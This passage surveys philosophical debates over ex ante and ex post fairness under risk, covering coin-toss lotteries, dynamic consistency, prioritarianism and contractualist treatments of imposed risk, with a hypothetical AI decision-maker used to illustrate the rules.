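Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that whether the full-information argument rules out tossing a coin for the dose depends on why lotteries are fair. The argument seems to rule it out because an informed judge would find the toss and the gift equally good. On what they call the prophylactic view, a lottery is fair only because it prevents favouritism, while on the distributive view, an equal chance is itself a share of something valuable. Bob's chance adds nothing to his well-being once he has lost, but it remains true that he had it.

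If the distributive view is correct, a full description of each outcome includes the chances people had, so the toss can be better than the gift without violating state dominance. Broome got the same result by counting unfairness as a harm to Bob. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve instead leave unfairness out of Bob's utility, so they can weigh well-being and fairness separately.

In the dose example, the toss and the gift both score 0.25 under Fleurbaey's rule. Suppose a judge adds an amount b to the toss's value in each state because the loser had a fair chance. The toss then beats the gift for any positive b, but it beats the weaker drug, which scores 0.4, only if b exceeds 0.15. So a judge can share Diamond's intuition about the toss and still hand out the weaker drug. She has to decide for herself how large b is, and whether a coin that has already landed out of sight gives Bob the same kind of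 chance as one still in the air, because state dominance doesn't settle either question. Fleurbaey left an explicit treatment of fair lotteries to future research.

Other proposals build fair chances into the formula rather than into the outcomes. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, start from a Gini rule for people's average allocations and add a quadratic term for how closely people's fortunes move together. One extra parameter lets the rule accommodate both a preference for "shared destiny", as in the untested batch, and a preference for fair lotteries over unfair allocations. The rule can also favour certain fairness over fairness in expectation. This covers most of what people say about these cases. But if outcomes are described only by who gets the dose, a judge who treats the patients alike and uses such a rule to prefer the toss to the gift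 violates state dominance, like everyone else with a Diamond preference.

### The largest expected cost and the expected largest cost

Judging choices before or after uncertainty resolves also leads to different results when people can lie about their interests. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* studies a planner who asks people where they live, then chooses a place for a public facility, aiming to protect whoever is farthest from it. Ex ante, she minimises the largest expected distance, max E[distance]. Ex post, she minimises the expected largest distance, E[max distance], which is always at least as large.

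Suppose Ann and Bob live at −1 and 1 on a straight road, and a planner must choose where to build a facility. At the midpoint, it is certain to be a distance of 1 from each of them. But if the planner always builds at the midpoint of the reported addresses, Bob can claim to live at 3 and get the facility built at his real address. A lottery removes this incentive to lie. If the planner builds at one of the two ends of the reported range, each with probability ½, Bob's lie only risks moving the facility beyond his house. When both tell the truth, each ends up 0 or 2 from the facility, for an expected distance of 1, which is as good as the midpoint when the planner evaluates ex ante. With more people on the road, everyone's expected distance is half the distance between the two outermost people, wherever they live.

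Ex post, the same lottery is twice as bad as the midpoint, because somebody always has to travel a distance of 2. On a line, a procedure that gives nobody a reason to lie can at best guarantee an expected longest distance of 1.5 times the optimum. One procedure achieves this by building at the midpoint half the time and at each end a quarter of the time. Bob's lie would then bring the midpoint to his door but move the nearer end away from it, so his expected distance would stay the same.

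In the plane, the paper gives an honest procedure that stays within 1.598 times the optimum ex ante, and proves that no honest procedure can guarantee better than 1.605 times the optimum ex post. As the number of dimensions grows, the advantage disappears and both guarantees approach 2, which the planner could achieve by always building at the same person's address. The ex ante guarantees on the road and in the plane are provably better, but this doesn't show that the ex ante standard is fairer. On the road, the lottery gets a perfect score because that standard treats an even chance of travelling 0 or 2 as no worse than travelling 1 for certain, which an ex post egalitarian denies.

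## What to do once the coin has landed: consistency over time

Anyone who ranks tossing a coin for the dose above giving it outright has to say what should happen after the toss. An AI that applies the square-root rule ex ante and chooses again after each toss will keep tossing, because a new toss always scores higher than giving the dose to the winner. Fleurbaey traces this objection to Myerson, Broome and Hammond.

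Such an AI wouldn't stop even if tossing used up the drug. Suppose 1% of what is left evaporates during each toss. If the remaining drug would bring a patient to v, handing it over scores √v. Tossing again scores 2√(0.99v/2), or about 1.41√v, which is higher however small v is. After 100 tosses, 37% of the drug remains, and after 500, less than 1% does.

A second toss can undo the fairness of the first. If the AI gives Ann the dose on heads but tosses again on tails, Ann's chance is ½ + ¼ = ¾ and Bob's is ¼. Judged before the first toss, this plan scores √0.75 + √0.25 ≈ 1.37, against 1.41 for a single toss whose result the AI respects. Under this rule, then, planning a second toss is worse beforehand, but tossing again is better once the first toss has landed tails. Andreoni and colleagues also observe this reversal in the laboratory.

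### A tree with one later choice

Decision theorists draw such problems as trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or learns something. To keep the tree small, suppose there is time for only one toss. Suppose also that Ann would get a biscuit with the dose, so the dose is worth 1.05 to her and 1 to Bob.

```
Start
├── give Ann the dose ................. Ann 1.05, Bob 0
└── toss the coin
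    ├── heads (½): give Ann the dose .. Ann 1.05, Bob 0
    └── tails (½): choose
        ├── give Bob the dose ......... Ann 0, Bob 1
        └── give Ann the dose ......... Ann 1.05, Bob 0
```

The argument uses two principles. According to *Separability*, a choice should depend only on what can still happen, so the agent should choose at any point as if the tree began there. According to *Reduction*, a plan is exactly as good as its prospect, meaning what each person gets in each state.

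1. Before the toss, the AI compares plans. By reduction, obeying the coin scores √0.525 + √0.5 ≈ 1.43. Giving Ann the dose whatever the coin shows amounts to an outright gift and scores √1.05 ≈ 1.02. The AI therefore plans to obey the coin.
2. The coin lands tails. By separability, the AI now compares giving Ann the dose, which scores 1.02, with giving it to Bob, which scores 1. It gives the dose to Ann.
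3. The AI has not carried out the plan it judged best, so it is dynamically inconsistent.

Any Diamond preference, not just one that uses square roots, produces the same conflict if the biscuit is small enough, provided that small improvements make only small differences to the ranking.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned this kind of conflict into a general argument for expected utility theory by deriving the independence axiom from conditions on behaviour in decision trees. Suppose an agent prefers option A to option B and faces a tree in which a coin toss leads either to a third option, C, or to a choice between A and B. By separability, she picks A if she reaches the choice. If she is dynamically consistent, she must have planned before the toss to pick A. By reduction, she must then prefer an even mixture of A and C to an even mixture of B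 and C, as the independence axiom requires.

In Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), Hammond recalls travelling between two French conferences in 1980 with a paper about a problem for egalitarians like himself. An allocation that is efficient ex ante and equal at the start rarely stays equal once the uncertainty resolves. On the way, he realised that one of his earlier results about decision trees also applied to trees with chance events, where it implied independence. He rewrote the paper to say that dynamic consistency requires ex post evaluation.

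Hammond regards separability as close to a tautology. By the time an agent reaches a choice, he argues, her earlier plans are essentially irrelevant, and what she would do in the remaining part of the tree is what she will do. (He calls this principle "dynamic consistency", a name that most other writers keep for carrying out the original plan.)

### The mother who would not toss again

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) rejects separability to defend people who violate independence. Its best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Before the toss, Benjamin has her confirm this preference in writing. When he loses, he shows her what she wrote and demands another toss. She replies that he had his chance,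 and gives the treat to Abigail.

Benjamin's mother valued the toss because each child could win, and she never valued the two possible results separately. She therefore has no reason to disregard Benjamin's chance of winning when she decides what to do now that he has lost, although his demand assumes that she should treat the situation after the toss as a new problem. In Machina's view, a risk that someone has already borne has been consumed, but it is still relevant.

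*Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) extends the point to anyone who cares about fair procedures as well as fair results. Such a person has to give up either separability or dynamic consistency. If she gives up separability, even the loser can find the result acceptable, since he might have won the whole prize. Trautmann and Wakker doubt that people reliably think this way, because after the draw they see the actual allocation but not the alternative. They suggest that organisations can help by binding their members to a fair procedure in advance.

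In the interview with Mongin, Hammond makes two objections to Machina's approach. First, if the rest of a tree differs from a tree that starts at the same point, he asks why this should be true only where there is risk. Without separability, he loses his argument that a rational agent must have a consistent ranking of options. Second, he points out that an agent facing any decision would have to worry about what came before it, including her own past resolutions.

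Machina's mother can answer the first objection. She has a specific reason to look back, which is that Benjamin had a chance, and where nobody had a chance she can choose as Hammond would. The second is harder to answer. If past chances count, Benjamin may ask about last week's toss, which Abigail also won. Harsanyi thought that birth was a lottery that everybody had already entered, and the mother needs to explain why the toss for the treat counts and birth does not. She can reasonably say that she held the toss to settle this question, but that is a moral judgment about which chances are relevant, and it doesn't come from decision theory.

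### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An agent whose preferences will change can respond in several ways. A *myopic* chooser picks whatever plan looks best at each moment, ignoring that she will later abandon it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed when choosing now. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where she would choose differently if she started afresh. In the tree above, they behave as follows.

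| Chooser | At the start | After tails | Ann's chance of the dose | Bob's chance of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Tosses, intending to obey the coin | Gives Ann the dose | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Gives Ann the dose | No toss takes place | 1 | 0 |
| Resolute | Tosses, intending to obey the coin | Gives Bob the dose | ½ | ½ |

The myopic chooser tosses the coin without realizing that she will give Ann the dose however it lands. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would do the same, so the toss is pointless for her and she skips it if it takes any time at all. Only the resolute chooser gives Bob a real chance, unless the sophisticated chooser has a sealed machine that tosses the coin and releases the dose, leaving her no later choice to make. The updateless agents that some AI theorists defend resemble the resolute chooser.

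Most decision theorists think that rationality requires sophistication. If they are right, the table shows that a rational agent with a Diamond preference can act on it only when she can commit in advance to following the coin's result, which is awkward for supporters of the toss.

Epstein and Segal's reply favours the resolute chooser. As Fleurbaey reports it, an ex ante egalitarian can be dynamically consistent if she lets her decisions depend on the past and computes people's expected utilities at only one relevant time. For the dose, that time is just before the toss, when Ann and Bob each had an even chance. The AI has no reason to compute their chances again after the coin lands tails.

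This stops the endless tossing, but we still have to decide which time is relevant. Suppose that after Bob wins, but before he receives the dose, a third patient arrives whose need is just as great. If the relevant time was before the toss, Bob gets the dose and the new patient gets no chance at it. If the relevant time is now, all three should enter a new draw, and Bob may lose the dose he won. Which time we should choose depends on whether winning the toss strengthened Bob's claim, and we cannot determine that from a formula for combining expected utilities.

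### Chances as benefits that last

A resolute chooser seems to act against her present judgment. After tails she gives Bob the dose, although she would prefer to give it to Ann if she started afresh. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), argue that someone who cares about chances for their own sake need not act against her judgment, because after tails she still thinks it best to keep to the plan.

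They start from the hypothesis that a chance of getting something is good for a person in itself, apart from whatever it leads to, and that extra chance matters less the more of it a person already has. Chance here means objective probability, not anyone's degree of belief. If so, a half chance of the dose is worth more than half as much as the dose for certain, and two half chances are worth more than one certainty. This explains why the toss is better than the gift.

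The main example has three people. The decision-maker can give a good to the first, or pay a small cost to toss a coin between the other two. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person avoids the cost, and the decision-maker seems to have no further use for the result. A myopic chooser would then switch to the first person, and a sophisticated one who expected to switch wouldn't toss.

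Bradley and Stefánsson think this reasoning overlooks a benefit. Tossing the coin gave two people a chance, and part of the value of that chance doesn't depend on how the coin lands. If the decision-maker now ignores the result, she destroys this benefit, because then neither of them could have won. Someone who cared enough about chances to toss the coin therefore has a reason to honour the result. She can foresee that she will do so, which makes it sensible to toss in the first place. Her choice is both sophisticated and faithful to her plan, which they call "wise choice", a term borrowed from Wlodek Rabinowicz.

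In the tree with the biscuit, giving Ann the dose after tails beats giving it to Bob by √1.05 − 1, or about 0.025. An AI that values an honoured chance at more than this will give Bob the dose. An AI that values it at less will give Ann the dose, and it should predict this and skip the toss. So the argument makes a Diamond preference consistent only if, at the time of the later choice, the honoured chance is worth more to the agent than whatever it could gain by switching.

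This also clarifies when Machina's mother can truthfully tell her son Benjamin that he had his chance. He had it only if she would have given him the treat had he won the coin toss. If she would have found a reason to favour Abigail anyway, her answer is false.

#### Which premise goes

Whether this account violates separability depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we describe an outcome only by who gets the dose, the AI's choice after tails depends on a chance it gave Bob in the past, and separability fails. If we also include the chances people had, "Bob gets the dose he won" differs from "Bob gets the dose", and the AI can choose by looking only at outcomes that are still possible. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that we must then describe the original choice between the toss and the gift in the same detail, or reduction fails. With that description, preferring the toss no longer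 violates state dominance either. Broome did much the same when he counted unfairness as a harm. Hammond is also open to this approach, and suggests in the interview that a concern for equal opportunities belongs among the consequences that affect people's welfare.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't settle which description is better. They concede that separability holds formally under the detailed one, but perhaps not in spirit. Hammond's proof is unaffected, but an opponent of the toss can no longer use it to show that the preference is irrational and must instead show that past chances are not worth caring about.

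Bradley and Stefánsson do not defend every violation of independence in this way. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because in each case they know the chance of winning the bet they prefer. If they learn before betting that the ball is not green, the two choices become identical, and at least one of their plans no longer fits their preferences. Sticking to that plan would mean ignoring what they have learned, and it would preserve nothing of value. Fairness is different because the past toss gave somebody something that a later choice can take away. In Ellsberg's case, Bradley and Stefánsson reject reduction instead. A bettor who expects news before she chooses is in a different position from one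 who has to choose now, and she may value the corresponding plans differently.

#### Avoiding information

An AI that tosses a coin to choose fairly between two patients has to decide which patient wins on heads before it knows the result. If a reliable forecaster offered to tell it how the coin would land, it should decline until it had assigned heads and tails, because assigning them afterwards would mean picking a winner. This looks odd under expected utility theory, in which free information can't make a choice worse as long as the options stay the same.

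Bradley and Stefánsson accept this implication and deny that it counts against them. The AI would avoid learning the result early only because knowing it would interfere with its aim of equalising chances, and if that aim is permissible, so is avoiding the knowledge. They seem right about the coin, since the result is no evidence of who needs the dose more. A coin that has already landed out of sight is a harder case for their definition of chance. Most people would happily use such a coin, but the objective probability of heads is then 0 or 1, although nobody knows which, so it is unclear why it should share out chances in their sense.

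#### The second toss again

They answer the demand for another toss by pointing out that it would spoil the equal chances the first toss gave Ann and Bob. If the AI tosses once more when Bob wins the first toss, Ann's overall chance is three quarters and Bob's is one quarter.

That works against a decision-maker who would have let the result stand if Ann had won, but not against one who would have tossed again either way, because each patient's overall chance then stays at one half. A fixed number of extra tosses is pointless but not unfair. Only an endless series is bad for everyone, because it leaves both patients untreated. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation that also covers this case, from the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen. He suggests that once the coin has landed, the winner owns the good and the loser no longer has a claim to it. This gives the AI a reason to stop,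 but one unrelated to how chances are distributed.

### A sequence that is worse for everyone

The example so far has been an indivisible dose, but many people who evaluate ex ante hold a broader theory, *prioritarianism*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The square-root rule is one version. Ex ante prioritarians apply such a rule to people's expectations. Their standard argument against ex post prioritarians has been that only the ex ante version satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that they lose this advantage when a choice follows a chance event.

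His abstract example could arise in a hospital. A test will show whether a new treatment suits Ann or Bob, and the two results are equally likely. After the test, the AI can give both patients the standard treatment, which brings each to 1. Or it can give the new treatment to the patient it suits, which brings that patient to 1.6 but takes resources away from the other, who ends up at 0.5.

| Plan | Ann expects | Bob expects | Square-root score before the test |
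|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, whatever the test shows | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New treatment only if it suits Ann | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| New treatment only if it suits Bob | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.01 |
| New treatment, whatever the test shows | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

Once the test result is in, no uncertainty remains. The new treatment scores √1.6 + √0.5 ≈ 1.97 and the standard treatment scores 2, so the AI uses the standard treatment whichever patient the new one suits. Before the test, each patient therefore expects 1, although both would expect 1.05 if the AI always used the new treatment. The AI satisfies the Pareto principle at every choice, but its plan is worse in expectation for both patients.

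Other concave functions give the same result with different numbers. Concavity guarantees that some loss to one of two equally well-off people outweighs a slightly larger gain to the other, which is all an example of this form needs. Sophistication doesn't help either, because the AI has no choice to make until after the test. Myerson's egalitarian group, which did worse by waiting to see which therapist came, was in a similar position.

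A defender of ex ante prioritarianism might say that the better plan isn't available before the test, since the AI can't make its later self comply. Gustafsson answers that the later self refuses only because it follows that theory, which is the one under examination. He also says that it seems possible for an agent to intend to follow a plan it knows it will abandon, though forming that intention may be irrational.

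The ex ante prioritarian could instead become resolute and judge every choice by people's expectations at some privileged earlier time. Judged from before the test, always using the new treatment is best, so the AI would use it. Gustafsson objects that the choice of time seems arbitrary, because where a decision tree begins depends on how someone drew it. One could use the time of the first choice each agent ever faces. But suppose one agent makes the choice if the new treatment turns out to suit Ann, another makes it if the treatment turns out to suit Bob, and neither has faced a choice before. Each would use the standard treatment, and together they would again leave both patients with worse expectations. One could also go back to the beginning of time, but people who might never have existed may have had no expectations then.

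His other complaint is that a resolute prioritarian sometimes knowingly favours the better off. Suppose the test shows that the new treatment suits Ann. No uncertainty remains, and the AI could leave both patients at 1, but it chooses to raise Ann to 1.6 and let Bob fall to 0.5. A theory that gives priority to the worse off was supposed to rule this out, since Ann's gain is only slightly larger than Bob's loss.

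This second complaint seems more serious. An agent could answer the charge of arbitrariness by adopting a convention, such as judging a plan from when it first affects the people concerned. But no choice of starting time gives Bob a reason why a prioritarian should let him fall to 0.5. The AI could say that he had an equal chance of the better result and would have asked for the plan himself. That answer is respectable, but it relies on his earlier consent or on a fair bargain rather than on the idea that the worse off come first.

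An AI that could bind itself before the test would do so, because at that point it scores the new treatment at 2.05 and the standard one at 2. Gustafsson replies that his example includes no such option. He also finds it implausible that adopting a plan could change the moral value of the later outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson rely on a similar idea when they say that honouring a coin toss preserves a benefit. Their version is easier to accept, because a toss can change what the AI owes the winner, much as a promise would.

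A comparable benefit is harder to find in Gustafsson's case. When the AI breaks its word after a toss, it takes the dose from the person who won it. If it abandons the new treatment after the test, both patients have equal chances and end up at 1, and the only person who loses is the one who would have been better off than the other. Someone who tosses a coin for the last dose because it can't be shared can favour the standard treatment both before and after the test. Her view then conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle from the start, but she never has to go back on a plan.

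## Imposing risks on people: whose complaint counts

Every rule so far ranks options by how good they are overall. But someone harmed by a policy may want a reason why she in particular should have to bear the harm. *Contractualism*, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), makes such reasons the test of right and wrong. An act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

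Scanlon limits what counts as a reasonable rejection. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. A person also cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In practice, a contractualist finds the strongest individual complaint against each option and picks the option where that complaint is weakest.

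*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to rescue him is to interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. No viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football, so rescuing Jones takes priority however many millions are watching. A utilitarian would leave him there if the audience were large enough.

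Jones's pain is certain, but most harmful acts only make harm more likely, and contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint a person at risk has. An *ex ante* complaint discounts the harm by its probability. An *ex post* complaint counts the full harm to whoever ends up harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that will be. Choosing between them is like choosing whether to apply the minimum rule to people's expectations or to their outcomes in each state, except that a complaint measures what someone loses compared with an alternative, not how badly off she ends up.

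### Whoever steps on the mine

Scanlon originally chose the ex post reading. One of his reasons, which Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, was that the ex ante reading could leave nobody with a complaint against a rule that forces a few randomly chosen people into painful and dangerous medical experiments. Such a rule might advance medicine so much that it improved everybody's prospects.

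Sophia Reibetanz gave another reason in 1998. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. One of them is certain to set it off, but nobody knows which. A villager has the only device that can remove the mine, but if she goes out in the bad weather to use it, she will get pneumonia. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Ex ante, each labourer's complaint is 1/100 × 10, a tenth of the villager's, so she need not go. Reibetanz thought this was wrong, because if we know that somebody will be injured, not knowing who is no reason to count the injury at a hundredth of its size.

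Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the problem lies in when contractualists ask people to agree. Suppose the 101 people had to agree on a rule before they knew who would have the device. Each would face a small chance of pneumonia if the mine were removed and the same chance of an injury ten times worse if it were left, so all of them would want it removed. But people who agree that early will usually choose whatever does the most good in total, which is the result contractualists wanted to avoid.

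The ex post reading would forbid many ordinary activities. Parts sometimes fall off aircraft, and with enough flights, one will badly hurt somebody below. That person's complaint is stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to stay at home, so the ex post reading forbids flying. The same reasoning forbids driving and building bridges. Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for the result, in which someone can veto virtually every action.

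Scanlon answered that people may impose risks if they take reasonable precautions, since a stricter standard would be "too confining". Fried replies that we can always avoid more harm by doing less of whatever causes it, so we still have to decide how much to give up for safety. This seems hard to do without weighing one person's death against small benefits to many others.

### Frick's three vaccines

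*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante reading with a choice described in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect on the million children | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
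| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, and 1,000 children whose names we know die | Certain death | Death |

Ex ante, Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 is worst. Ex post, Vaccine 1 is best, because some children, probably about 1,000, will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2.

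Frick argues from the case of a single child. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to a child and Vaccine 1 is worth 8, so anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell each of them, including those who die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

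Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument suggests the reply that some child's guardian would object if fully informed. Frick answers with the case of Clara, the only child at risk, who takes Vaccine 2. If she is unlucky, she has no complaint. An unlucky child among the million faced the same odds, and her complaint could be stronger only because somebody else would probably have died if she had not. Frick argues that treating her complaint as stronger for this reason combines the complaints of different people across different possible outcomes.

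Frick's answer works better against contractualists than against egalitarians, who can object to the unequal outcome itself. A contractualist has to find a person with a complaint, but each child wants Vaccine 2 before the vaccination. Scanlon himself later moved to the ex ante view and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

### When a later step singles someone out

The medical experiments also improve everyone's prospects, so Frick adds a "decomposition test" to rule them out. If a policy consists of several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to everyone when someone performs it. The experiments fail because, after the draw, a researcher would have to experiment on a particular unwilling person and could not justify this to her. Vaccine 2 passes because no later step requires anyone to act against a child who is known to lose by it.

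Frances Kamm's ambulance cases, which Fried discusses, have the same structure. A town may let its ambulances speed if speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But Kamm thinks the town may not commit its drivers in advance to run over a pedestrian whenever five patients would die if the driver braked. The pedestrian might have agreed to this policy earlier, but by the time the driver sees her, the policy is no longer in her interest.

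Kamm's driver decides again when the moment comes, whereas a resolute driver would follow the plan. Fried asks why the later moment should take priority over the earlier one, since the pedestrian was the same person earlier, when agreeing to the plan was in her interest. Whether someone knows her fate at the time of a decision can depend merely on how a philosopher wrote the example.

The decomposition test also weakens Frick's main argument. He supports Vaccine 2 with the ex ante Pareto principle, which favors plans that give everyone better prospects, but the test can reject such plans. Steuwer describes a wartime story, possibly invented, about an air base whose pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them, chosen by lot, had flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel, the other half could have stayed on the ground. Each pilot's chance of survival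 would have doubled, but the pilots refused. The test also rejects the plan, because the commanders would have had to send particular men to certain death. Anyone who accepts this result has to explain why a better chance for each person justifies the vaccine but not the lottery. Frick answers that the lottery requires a further act against a known person. That explanation is plausible for forced experiments but harder to accept here, because rejecting the lottery leaves every pilot half as likely to survive.

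### One trapped miner and two future deaths

Frick's view favours victims we can identify in advance. Jones, this time a miner, will die underground unless we mount an expensive rescue. Spending the same money on mine safety would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other workers, saving two lives on average. Frick says we should rescue Jones, because he would otherwise die, whereas each worker would miss out on at most a two-percentage-point reduction in risk.

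He thinks ex post contractualists must let Jones die, since they would count two future deaths against one. Rüger disagrees, because the safety work might save nobody and has only about a 60% chance of saving at least two workers. An ex post contractualist can take these odds into account without treating the average as a prediction.

With 1,000 other workers, the safety work would save about 20 lives, but no individual worker's complaint would be any stronger. Frick concedes that his theory "goes too far" in this case, and he would let the number of deaths count as a separate, non-contractualist consideration. Rüger points out that ex post contractualists could add the same consideration to permit Vaccine 2, and that a theory explains little by itself if it has to be supplemented whenever it gives the wrong answer.

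Rüger's other objection involves a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass, and a shot would kill her. The other 25 boxes are stronger, and shots at them would disfigure the people inside, lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. We must tell the villain to shoot either at Zeta's box or at the other 25. Every contractualist would spare Zeta.

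Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, so each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being there. Each expects 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should therefore have the person in the weak box killed, but with only 20 hostages we should spare that person. On this view the two options are equally good at 21, although adding hostages doesn't change what any of them could suffer. Rüger considers this the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. Frick calls it counting the numbers without aggregating, and each hostage would indeed want us to choose this way.

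Ignorance can also make a policy permissible. Suppose a test finds 1,000 children for whom a vaccine is useless, but the computer loses their names. Each child now has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, so on Frick's view we may use this vaccine instead of Vaccine 1. If someone recovers the names, we may no longer do so. Before learning anything, all the parents would have a reason to hope that the names stay lost.

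John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a similar tension in public health between helping the people most at risk and saving the greatest number. John thinks ex ante contractualism gives intuitive answers in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all our intuitions.

### One risk in a million, borne in four ways

Suppose a treatment gives ten million people a small benefit and exposes each to a one in a million risk of death. Fried uses these figures for a flu vaccine. On average, ten people will die. Let death be a loss of 1 and the benefit a gain of 0.00001. The benefit is then ten times each person's expected loss of 0.000001, so everyone has a reason to accept the treatment.

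If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. But the risk could instead be shared, so that the treatment has a one in a million chance of killing all ten million people and otherwise kills nobody. The average number of deaths is still ten. In two other possible cases, ten people have a gene that makes the treatment fatal, and we either know who they are or don't.

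| How the risk falls | Average deaths | Chance of any death | Frick's ex ante view | Steuwer's ex ante view | Ex post view | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known people have the gene | 10 | 100% | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Ten unknown people have the gene | 10 | 100% | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Independent risks | 10 | 99.995% | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
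| Shared risk | 10 | 0.0001% | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The utilitarian adds up benefits worth 100 and deaths that cost 10, so how the risk falls makes no difference.

The table assumes that ex post contractualists discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the chance that anyone is harmed at all. Steuwer argues that they need a rule like this, because otherwise a tiny chance of a harmless outcome could change their verdict. Under this rule, the worst-off person's complaint is almost 1 with independent risks but only 0.000001 with the shared risk, which is less than the complaint of someone who misses the benefit. The ex post view therefore forbids the treatment with independent risks, which will probably kill about ten people, but allows the one with the shared risk, which has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all ten million.

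Fleurbaey's rule also favours shared risks, but for egalitarian reasons that are of little use to a contractualist. Someone who dies from an independent risk faced the same odds and lost as much as someone who dies from a shared risk.

An ex post contractualist could restore equal treatment by adding up the ten million small complaints against the shared risk. But Steuwer objects that the contractualist must then explain why the football viewers' small complaints don't add up against Jones. She might say that a small risk of death is a different kind of complaint from missing some football. On theories of this sort, called *partial aggregation*, many fairly serious harms can outweigh a very serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) examines how to apply such theories to risk. Steuwer replies that if small risks of death can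 add up, an ex ante contractualist can add them up too, and loses much of the reason to switch to the ex post view.

#### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer's own view depends on whether it is already determined who will die. It developed from three cases in *Risking life and limb* (Otsuka, 2015). To stop a deadly pathogen, a government must either cause one known man in Florida to lose a leg or expose each of 40 million Californians to a one in 40 million risk of death.

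- In the first case, dust will kill the one Californian who has a certain gene.
- In the second, a random roulette wheel in the sky will pick one Californian to kill.
- In the third, a separate random gun points at each Californian. The chance that at least one person dies is 63%, and the chance that at least two die is 26%.

Otsuka would injure the man in Florida to prevent either the dust or the wheel. Steuwer agrees about the dust but would let the wheel spin. "The Californian with the gene" already refers to a particular person, who is doomed if the government releases the dust, and our failure to find her does not weaken her complaint. Before the wheel spins, no particular person is doomed. Its victim will be unlucky, but she will have had a real chance of escaping.

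This gives an answer to Mahtani's problem about which names to use, since Steuwer picks descriptions that reveal people's objective chances. It also handles the case of the lost computer file, because recovering the names changes nobody's objective chance. But it also makes a vaccine's permissibility depend on whether its rare deaths come from inherited genes or random mutations, which Steuwer accepts. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level. If everything that happens is already settled, all victims are doomed, and Steuwer's view would forbid most of what the ex post view forbids.

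#### Counties, drivers and automated cars

Steuwer's strongest argument against the ex post view concerns polluted water that will make every Californian lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this, but it would give each person an independent one in 40 million risk of death. For the whole state, the chance of at least one death is 63%, which may be high enough to make releasing the chemical wrong on that view. For Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 people, the chance is just over 1%, which may not be. The state government would then be wrong to release the chemical, even though every county could permissibly release it with exactly the same effect on everyone.

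Fried makes a similar point about driving. One driver who drives at 40 miles per hour instead of 25 is very unlikely to kill anyone, while a speed limit of 40 is certain to lead to deaths. These are two descriptions of the same risks, and she argues that the standard of care shouldn't depend on which one we use.

The designers of automated cars would have to decide how to describe such risks, because the same software makes the same choice on many roads. Suppose that a car can pass a cyclist closely, at a risk of death to the cyclist of five in a million, or pull out further, at a risk of three in a million to each of its two passengers. Passing closely carries the lower total risk, five in a million against six, but an ex ante contractualist would prefer pulling out because the largest risk to any individual is then three in a million instead of five. Over ten million such encounters with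 different people, an average of 50 cyclists or 60 passengers would die. Someone is almost certain to die either way, and the strongest ex post complaints are equal. Scanlon allows such ties to be broken by the number of people affected, which favours passing closely.

The example of cyclists who share a road with cars is also an exception to Fried's claim that ex ante contractualism leads to roughly the same rules as adding up costs and benefits. She accepts that the two can differ when some people know they face more risk than others, but thinks such cases are exceptional.

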